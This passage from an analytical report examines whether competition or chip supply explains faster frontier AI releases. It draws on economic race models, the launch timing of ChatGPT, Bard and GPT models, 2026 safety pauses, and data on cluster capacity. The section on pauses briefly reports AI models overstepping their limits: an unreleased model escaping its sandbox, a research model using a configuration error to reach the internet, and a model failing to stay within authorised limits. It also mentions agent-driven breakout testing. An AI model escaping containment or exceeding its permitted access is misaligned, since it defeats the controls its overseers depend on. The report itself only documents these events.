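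The reply saves the race explanation but makes it harder to test, because bunched launches are no longer enough. As with the chips ordered in 2023, testing it requires evidence that competition changed a company's plans, and growing customer demand could easily have changed them in the same way. If all spending by AI companies counts as racing, no evidence could count against the explanation.

### Models in which companies choose their speed

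Economists have recently built models of this longer route, in which companies choose how fast to develop, not just when to release. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

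When the risk of disaster is low, both firms develop at full speed. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and self-interest alone can keep both firms from developing faster than safety advances. In between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. For example, suppose that developing together at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Both firms then do better if both hold back than if both race, provided racing carries a steady risk of disaster of more than about 10% a year.

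Fudenberg and Koh's model also bears on the claim that companies are holding unreleased AI models. When a firm can hide its progress until deployment, restraint is harder to sustain, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Long holding periods could therefore intensify a race even when nobody launches anything. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals made things worse. But their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep reacting to each other, and each holds back partly because it can see the other doing so.

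Gan (2026) quantifies a similar contest in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a future "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but going faster raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every company's stake.

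| Arrangement | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |
| Three companies, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months |

The common rule is the single share that would be most profitable for the companies jointly. The companies exceed it because, with three of them, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and because each hopes to take the prize from the others. A racing company therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require.

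The 18 months is an input to Gan's model. He took that figure, the number of companies (three) and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability, then calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed for that to be their best choice. He found that a year's head start must multiply a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Only the 69 months and the other rows of the table are results of the model. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no reward for speed, however strong, reproduces the half share he assumed.

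The table's finding that more companies race harder also depends on the assumption that adding a company doesn't add danger as long as they all spend the same share on capability. Each company then feels responsible for a smaller part of the danger. If each new company adds danger instead, competitive pressure peaks at three companies and then eases, and companies can slow down as more join. In both versions, newcomers bring their own computing power, but when chips are scarce, a new company may get them at the expense of the others.

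These models show that the race explanation is coherent. Companies that act in their own interest can end up going faster than any of them would like, and how much faster depends on what arriving first is worth and how many rivals there are. But we can't use the models to estimate how much sooner GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 came out because of competition. In all three models, only the fear of a disaster holds a company back. Companies with a chatbot to launch in 2023 had more ordinary reasons to wait, such as unreliable answers and the cost of serving millions of users. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development costs a firm nothing and always raises its profits, so without a serious risk of disaster, even a firm with no rivals would go at full speed, and competition would explain none of the pace.

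Gan's model also leaves out the effect that matters most to the defenders' reply, which is that a race can attract more money or chips. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is racing. Companies can change only the share of it that they devote to capability, and moderate changes to that share have little effect. Cutting it from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 22. Measuring competition's effect on past releases would require comparing companies that had similar chips and methods but faced different amounts of rivalry, and there are too few frontier companies for that comparison. More useful evidence comes from particular launches where someone recorded at the time why the date moved.

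## Release dates that rivals changed, and some that they did not

Companies rarely share their release calendars, so most claims that a company changed a launch date because of a rival rely on what insiders told journalists. There is enough testimony to examine three launches: ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's chatbot Bard a few months later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Companies also began to announce delays in 2026, so it is possible to examine whether companies slow down when their rivals do.

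### ChatGPT's two weeks

OpenAI had two chat projects in 2022, according to a Reuters report of June 2026 that Inside Retail republished. Some employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's best models, while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. At one point OpenAI officials considered launching the assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT launched on 30 November, 104 days before GPT-4.

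Reuters attributes this to four unnamed people describing events more than three years old. Four is a good number of sources for this kind of story, but employees who heard the same explanation from the same manager would all repeat it, and only Altman knows how much the rumour influenced him. The speed is better supported than the motive, because Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT and helped to launch it, spoke on the record to Lenny's Newsletter about the ten days between the decision to ship and Altman's tweet announcing the product.

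OpenAI executives have publicly described a more hesitant company. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that weeks before the launch, the executive team spent an entire meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT at all. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, some doubted that it was "worth our time". Willison (2025) recalls a February 2023 Forbes article reporting that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told the magazine that nobody at OpenAI was "that enamored by it".

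The two versions are compatible, because a rumour could easily have tipped the decision if managers were unsure whether the chatbot was worth releasing.

The 104 days are too precise an estimate of the time that the rivalry saved. OpenAI had only "considered" launching the assistant in March, and the assistant was a different project from Schulman's interface. Without the rumour, OpenAI might have launched a better chatbot in March, launched one later still, or dropped the idea. GPT-4's release date doesn't seem to have changed, since OpenAI officials had March 2023 in mind and it came out that month. The product that OpenAI rushed out was a chat interface for a model that had finished training early in 2022.

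Anthropic had kept its first chatbot from the public, and it released Claude a few months after ChatGPT. The fear of a rival's launch was apparently enough to hasten ChatGPT's release.

### Google's code red

The New York Times reported that after ChatGPT's success, Google's management declared a "code red" and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reassigned several teams to speed up work on AI. Pichai confirmed the pressure on stage at a 2025 conference, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

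The public dates also suggest haste. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reported that Pichai promised investors new AI products "very soon" on an earnings call and announced Bard the following week, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. At first only "trusted testers" could use Bard. Google promised public access within weeks, and Bard opened to the public in March. The announcement looks like the most clearly hurried part, because it came well before most people could try the product.

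Google may also have brought forward the release, but this is less certain. At the 2025 conference Pichai said that in "a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If he was counting from ChatGPT's launch, a few months later is March 2023, when Bard opened anyway, so the code red saved very little time. If he was counting from Bard's actual release, it saved a few months. His wording fits both readings, and he had a reason to make Google sound nearly ready, because otherwise it would seem that a much smaller company had caught it unprepared.

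Pichai said Google waited because its chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and wasn't yet at a level that people would accept from Google (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). According to City AM, he also argued that Google risked more damage to its reputation than OpenAI did. He said ChatGPT excited him because "the window had shifted".

This suggests that a rival's launch makes waiting riskier but can also make releasing a model less risky, which the usual race explanation leaves out. Once millions of people were happily using a chatbot that made things up, Google had less to lose by offering another. A company that releases a model for this reason isn't necessarily afraid of its rivals.

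Bard, Google's quick response to ChatGPT, ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google already had. LaMDA had been in the news in 2022, when a Google engineer called it "sentient". Google released its first Gemini model in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. The code red may have sped up Gemini's release.

### OpenAI's code red and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December Altman sent his staff a code red memo, which the technology site The Information obtained. He moved resources towards improving ChatGPT and delayed other work, including advertising plans. According to Goldman, he also told staff that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

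GPT-5.2 came out on Thursday 11 December, in the week Altman had named. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*, citing unnamed insiders, attributes the timing to an urgent push earlier that month to speed up development.

The memo makes that account hard to accept as it stands. By 1 December OpenAI already had a model good enough to test against Gemini 3 and a week to release it. An emergency that began that day could have affected the final adjustments, testing and launch materials, but it came too late to produce the model. If OpenAI did move the release forward because of Gemini 3, it probably decided to in the 13 days between Google's launch and the memo. Knowing the release date OpenAI had planned as of 17 November, the day before Google's launch, would settle whether it did.

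The memo is better evidence that competition moves staff between projects. OpenAI put more work into ChatGPT and less into advertising and other projects, so some products would have come sooner and others later. Counting only the hurried ones would overstate the effect on the company's total output. Altman also seems to have overestimated the danger. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, he told an interviewer that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than he had feared.

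### Whether two weeks is long enough to react

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking site Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow", and vice versa. But one company's release would fairly often come soon after the other's even if the two ignored each other.

Suppose launches fall at random, at an average rate of *r* per day. The chance of at least one in the next *t* days is then

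1 − e^(−*rt*).

By Segreto's counts, the six companies other than OpenAI together released a flagship about every 40 days in 2024 and about every 10 days in 2026. At those rates, the chance that at least one of them would release a flagship within two weeks of an OpenAI launch by coincidence was about 29% in 2024 and 74% in 2026. The chance that OpenAI would coincidentally follow a given Anthropic launch within two weeks rose from 13% to 33%.

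Rival companies now launch models close together by chance so often that counting close launches is nearly useless as a test of whether they are responding to each other. Even if a rival had deliberately responded to every OpenAI launch in 2026 within a fortnight, the share of those launches followed by a rival's within that time would have risen only from about 74% to 100%.

The cluster of launches in November 2026 is weaker evidence that companies were reacting to rivals than it first appears. Between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched models on five separate days. At Segreto's 2026 pace, ten days would typically have one or two such launches, and five or more would happen about 1% of the time. But people noticed these ten days because they were so busy. A year has about 36 ten-day periods, so the chance that at least one is this crowded is better than one in four.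 Google also made three of the five launches, all from its Gemini 4 family, and a company that launches a family in stages produces a cluster even if rivals do nothing.

A more direct approach is to ask what a company can change in the time available.

| Trigger | Response | Time between them | What the company already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour of an Anthropic chatbot, mid-November 2022 | ChatGPT | about two weeks | A trained model and work on a chat interface |
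| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Announcement of Bard | 68 days | LaMDA and an unfinished chatbot |
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days | A model that it could test by 1 December at the latest |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 days | A model whose knowledge ends in May 2026 |

Two weeks is enough time to put an interface on a finished model, choose a launch day or cut a test short, but far too little to pretrain a frontier model. According to TecAdmin, GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge ends on 18 May 2026, which suggests that OpenAI had gathered most of the pretraining data by then, nearly six months before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 may have had other effects, but it didn't cause OpenAI to start building Astra.

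Anthropic cut the price of its top model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens, and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI made the same cut, possibly in response. Both companies may instead have been passing on lower running costs, or OpenAI may already have been planning the cut. But the match is exact, and a price is among the last things a company has to set before a launch.

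The launch materials had certainly changed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares Astra with Fable 5.2 on several tests. On one test of multistep professional work, OpenAI reports that Astra led by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. OpenAI had therefore added results for a competitor's new model to its announcement within eight days. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) notes that Fable's score on this test leaves out nine tasks on which it had switched to a substitute model.

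OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra without taking first place. Mynavi News reports that the model scored 62 points on Artificial Analysis's index, three behind Fable 5.2 and two ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI competed on cost instead of training the model until it could lead. The average task on the index cost $4.00 with the new Astra, compared with $6.24 with the old one.

### What rivals do when a company pauses

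If companies release models quickly because they fear their rivals, they should slow down when a rival stops. The pauses and delays of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of this.

| Company | What it stopped or postponed | How long | Rivals' releases in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February to June | Meta's Muse Spark (8 April), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April) |
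| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Google's Gemini 4 Argon (13 October) and Carbon (10 November), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Too early to tell |

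OpenAI's first pause of the year came in the summer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The flagship GPT-6 Astra still came out on 3 September. A pause in training doesn't have to delay a model that is already trained.

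OpenAI's September pause in training began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days by the company's count.

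Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into this pause, before OpenAI made the pause public around 25 September. The release was therefore neither a response to the pause nor a refusal to wait.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a fairer test. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. When Google released Argon on 13 October, it would have had to assume, unless it had private information, that OpenAI was still paused. This is weak evidence against the idea that fear of OpenAI in particular sets Google's release dates. It is little evidence about fear of rivals in general, because Anthropic had not paused, so OpenAI's pause would have only partly relieved the pressure on Google.

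Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's later announcement is consistent with this, because it compares the everyday model, GPT-6.2 Sol, with GPT-6.1 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, as if there had been no 6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model, OpenAI's customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it. OpenAI accepted that delay in a month when Google was releasing new models, which is evidence against any version of the race explanation in which companies cannot delay a release.

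Safety may not have been the only motive for OpenAI's pauses. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists some cynical alternatives: the leading companies want to keep others out, want to limit their spending before going public, or have run out of computing power. The last has some support. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity. A company short of chips gives up less by postponing a training run, since its customers can use the chips.

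Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would move pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if the work wasn't done. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI.

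Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts, either. The newsletter also found that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had "recently" postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's parameters from theft. Tech Trenches presents this as an embarrassment for Anthropic, but the disclosure also makes the claim of a delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties. The newsletter concedes that something probably did move.

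Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn despite the delay, and both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out while it was deciding on or carrying out the postponement. A late start to pretraining would normally affect releases only months later, so whether rivals used the time to get ahead won't be clear until well into 2027. On the same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman propose shared safety standards but call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

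### How far the decisions support the race explanation

The evidence supports the first premise, that companies have models they could release sooner. OpenAI had a suitable model for most of 2022 before it released ChatGPT, and Google had LaMDA. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months.

The leaders of these companies clearly believe the second premise, that waiting does a company more harm when rivals are close. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Siddiqui reports that Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, which would be unnecessary if OpenAI could pause alone without losing ground. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait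 60 to 90 days, presumably for the same reason. All of them would also benefit from rules that bind their competitors, so the prospectus is the strongest evidence here.

How much a company loses by waiting also depends on its position. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. A company several months ahead can give up some of its lead to be cautious, but one that is level with its rivals has no lead to give up.

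The evidence for the third premise, that companies respond by releasing sooner, is weaker than commonly believed. ChatGPT is a good example, and its release may have moved forward by up to about three and a half months. Google hurried its announcement of Bard and may have hurried the release. GPT-5.2 may have come out a few weeks early, or on its original date. The sample also leans towards hurried launches, because the press is more likely to report a chief executive declaring an emergency than a product team keeping to its schedule. Safety problems and caution delayed releases by similar amounts (11 days, several weeks and about four months).

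None of this supports the fourth premise, that earlier releases account for the lasting fall in release gaps. For that, a rival would have to change how fast a company develops models, and these decisions mostly concern when to release a model that already exists. The closest evidence is in the Reuters report, in which three people said that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025. In both cases a rival changed what a company worked on, which matters more in the long run than a launch date. But neither example shows that the company began a training run sooner or bought more chips than it had planned. The only pretraining run in these accounts whose start date changed is Anthropic's next one, which Anthropic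 delayed.

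## Accelerator supply: when more chips mean more frequent models

The most obvious way to develop a model faster is to use more accelerators, but a company can also use the extra chips to train a bigger model in the same time.

### How long a training run takes

The length of a run depends on how much arithmetic the model needs and how fast the chips get through it:

*T* = *C* / (*n* × *p* × *u*)

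Here *T* is the time in seconds, *C* is the total number of arithmetic operations, *n* is the number of chips, *p* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *u* is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilisation is always well below 1 because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

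The examples below assume 35%. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, plausibly on a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Its successor, the H100, reaches 9.89 × 10¹⁴.

| Run | Operations | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-sized | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 A100s | 85 days |
| GPT-4-sized | 2 × 10²⁵ | 100,000 H100s | 6.7 days |
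| 25 times larger | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 H100s | 167 days |

The newer cluster cuts a GPT-4-sized training run from almost three months to a week, but training the larger model on it takes twice as long as OpenAI took to train GPT-4.

The first row depends on the assumed utilisation. GPT-4 would take 99 days at 30% and 59 days at 50%. Epoch AI estimates 95 days but calls its GPT-4 figures speculative because they rely on secondhand reports. It uses that label for estimates that could be wrong by a factor of about 30 in either direction.

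The formula also assumes that utilisation stays the same as a company adds chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that, in a three-month run, the time chips spend moving data starts to lower utilisation significantly above about 10²⁸ operations, 500 times the size of GPT-4's run.

### What companies did with the extra chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading AI clusters rose 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. About half of the growth came from more chips and half from faster ones. The largest system in the data performed like about 15,000 H100s in June 2023, 25,000 in June 2024 and 200,000 in March 2025, when it was xAI's Colossus. The data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and companies often keep their clusters secret,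 so the jump after June 2024 may have been less sudden than it looks.

Companies spent much of this power on bigger runs. Epoch AI lists estimates of the size and length of training for many well-known models, including these:

| Model | Released | Operations (× 10²⁵) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.03 | 15 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | 100 days |
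| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 35 | 90 days |

By these figures, xAI trained Grok 3 at about 18 times as many operations per day as GPT-4's training run. At that rate, xAI could have finished a GPT-4-sized run in five or six days, but it used 17 times as many operations in total, so the run took about as long as GPT-4's.

Epoch AI estimates that the time spent training the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better algorithms and chips. On the current trend, the largest runs will reach that limit around 2027. The trend among the largest models therefore doesn't support the idea that companies release more often because pretraining takes less time.

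The best models often don't come from the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, took less than three times as many training operations as GPT-4. On 100,000 H100s, a run three times the size of GPT-4's takes about 20 days. A company that kept its models at this scale while its clusters grew could have saved two months or more on each model, although companies don't publish how long these runs took.

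GPT-5, released in August 2025, was smaller than GPT-4.5 and very likely used less computing power in training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller because new post-training methods gave a better return than a larger pretraining run, and applying them to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too many chips for experiments. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI couldn't wait, partly because Anthropic's models kept beating its own at coding. OpenAI hasn't explained the choice. If Epoch AI is right, competition affected how OpenAI used its chips, because a company under less pressure could have trained a larger model and released it later.

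### Experiments and parallel projects

Most of a company's research computing goes to work other than the final training runs of its released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for those final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

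Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at the computing costs that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Final training runs took about 23% of MiniMax's research computing budget (about 12% without its video models) and 12% of Z.ai's. Their share of the actual computation is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments waste more of a chip's time through failed jobs and idle periods.

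More chips let a company finish its experiments sooner by running more of them at once. Suppose it has 40 ideas to test, and each test takes 1,000 chips for two weeks. With 4,000 chips it can run four tests at a time and needs 20 weeks. With 40,000 it can run them all together and finish in two. But researchers usually need the results of one set of tests to choose the next. If the 40 tests have to run in five rounds of eight, the work takes ten weeks on either 8,000 or 40,000 chips. The company can use the spare chips to test more ideas in each round, which should make the model better but won't make it arrive sooner.

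A company can also use the spare chips to train another model. Spread over 85 days, a GPT-4-sized run needs only about 7,900 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The run would have used 8% of the 2023 capacity but less than 0.5% of the 2025 capacity, though OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) calculates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month. A company with this much capacity can easily work on several models at once.

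This is probably the main way chips have made releases more frequent, but the returns seem to diminish quickly. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, but the average gap between its flagships only halved by Segreto's count, and it released no more models that beat its previous best than it had in 2024.

### Which chips came before ChatGPT

Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and announced the H100 in March 2022, so neither chip was designed in response to ChatGPT. OpenAI had also finished pretraining GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out. The computing power used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, according to figures cited by Pilz and colleagues. They attribute the growth of computing clusters mainly to investment, which rose after early commercial successes such as GPT-3 and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, both of which predate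 ChatGPT.

ChatGPT may still have contributed to this steady growth by giving funders a reason to keep paying for larger clusters. The hardware cost of a leading cluster has roughly doubled every year, and xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, so Colossus cannot have been part of a plan that predated ChatGPT.

Chip production grew in response to the new demand, but it took time. CNN's *The big bottleneck for AI*, published in 2023, reported a shortage that affected some leading AI companies and that analysts didn't expect to ease for at least a year. One bottleneck was advanced packaging, the step in which the manufacturer TSMC joins a processor to its memory. In July 2023 TSMC said it would roughly double its capacity for this step. Pilz and colleagues collected public estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, though some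 analysts think the 2024 figure was far higher.

The shortage could help to explain why GPT-4 led for almost a year and the number of record-setting models jumped only in 2024. Companies that rushed to order chips after ChatGPT had to wait for delivery and then train on them. Meanwhile, a company could often get more chips only if another got fewer, so competition affected who could train a large model more than how many such models the industry could train. But GPT-4 was also far ahead when it came out, and even rivals with enough chips needed time to work out how to match it. Google, which designs its own chips, did not release Gemini until December 2023.

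### Whether the companies with the most chips release fastest

If chips set the pace, the best-supplied companies should release most often. Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity make a rough test possible.

| Company | Capacity at the end of 2025, in H100s | Likely range | Release record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 5 models in 2025 that beat its own best |
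| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 4 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | No frontier language model from April 2025 to April 2026 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July |

Anthropic released as many models as OpenAI in 2025 with about two thirds of its computing capacity, and it has released them faster than OpenAI in 2026. Google, which may have had more chips than anyone, was slower than both. Meta had computing capacity equivalent to roughly a million H100s and released no frontier language model for a year.

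xAI had the largest known single cluster in early 2025 but took nearly five months to get from Grok 3 to Grok 4. OpenAI's average gap that year was 72 days and Anthropic's was 80. A single huge cluster mainly helps a company do one very large run. For keeping several projects going, total capacity matters more, and OpenAI already had nearly twice as much as Colossus at the end of 2024. xAI's capacity has grown since then, but SpaceX, its parent company, now rents some of it to Anthropic and Google. According to AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026), Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 of its GPUs. Apparently xAI's owner thought that those chips were worth more as a source of income than as a way to speed up Grok.

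With only five companies and such wide ranges, the test can't rule out a moderate effect. Total capacity is also an imperfect measure of research capacity, because companies with popular models have to use many of their chips to serve customers. Anthropic may therefore have had fewer chips left for research than the table implies, and xAI more. Still, if chips were the main influence on release pace, Meta probably wouldn't have gone a year without a release.

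### Shortages and the releases they held up

The shortage returned in 2026, as companies began to use AI agents, which need far more computing power than chatbots. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the hourly rental price of Nvidia's latest chips rose 48% in two months, to $4.08. According to AI Central, TSMC had sold all its advanced packaging capacity through the end of the year. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) reports that the major makers of the memory used in these chips had also committed all their supply for 2026, and that Indian start-ups were waiting three or four months for GPUs. An analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) said electrical power and grid connections were also in short supply.

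Companies have blamed chip shortages for restricted releases, though mostly for short delays or for products other than their flagships. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, only subscribers to its $200-a-month plan could use it at first. Altman said the company was out of GPUs and would add tens of thousands the following week and open the model to cheaper plans. In 2026 OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had to decide which projects to shelve for lack of computing power. Google told Meta in March that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, which disrupted several of Meta's internal projects.

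A company short of chips can protect its flagship models by cutting something else, as OpenAI did with Sora, though companies with far fewer chips have less to cut. When a company does this, the shortage has little visible effect on how often it releases flagships, even if it reduces the company's total output.

### Chinese companies and export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which makes Chinese companies a useful comparison. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, all of which built on V3.

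DeepSeek's example shows that a company can release updates often with relatively few chips, but not that it could produce new base models as often, since it was still updating V3 a year later. Other Chinese developers also release models quickly on small budgets. Denain and Wu estimate a year's research computing at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, about 3 to 4% of OpenAI's. Companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments because others have already shown what works. The larger share of computing that MiniMax used for final training runs fits that explanation, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

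The clearest evidence that chips affect the release pace comes from Moonshot, which released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Moonshot rents much of its computing power overseas. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing. According to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company expects its six-month interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses access to overseas computing entirely. The forecast comes from one anonymous person, but it is the company's own estimate of how much its release pace depends on chips.

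Z.ai's delay is harder to interpret. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but fell behind. One source blamed this partly on American companies' efforts to block distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expects the limits on distillation to slow interim releases, which depend on post-training, and the limits on computing to disrupt the large pretraining runs behind new flagships.

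The rule will soon provide a better test. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and US officials will decide case by case. Moonshot would release its next flagship, Kimi K4, in January if it kept to its usual schedule, but the person familiar with its operations thinks the release could slip to the middle of the year.

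## Investment as a separate cause or as the way competition works

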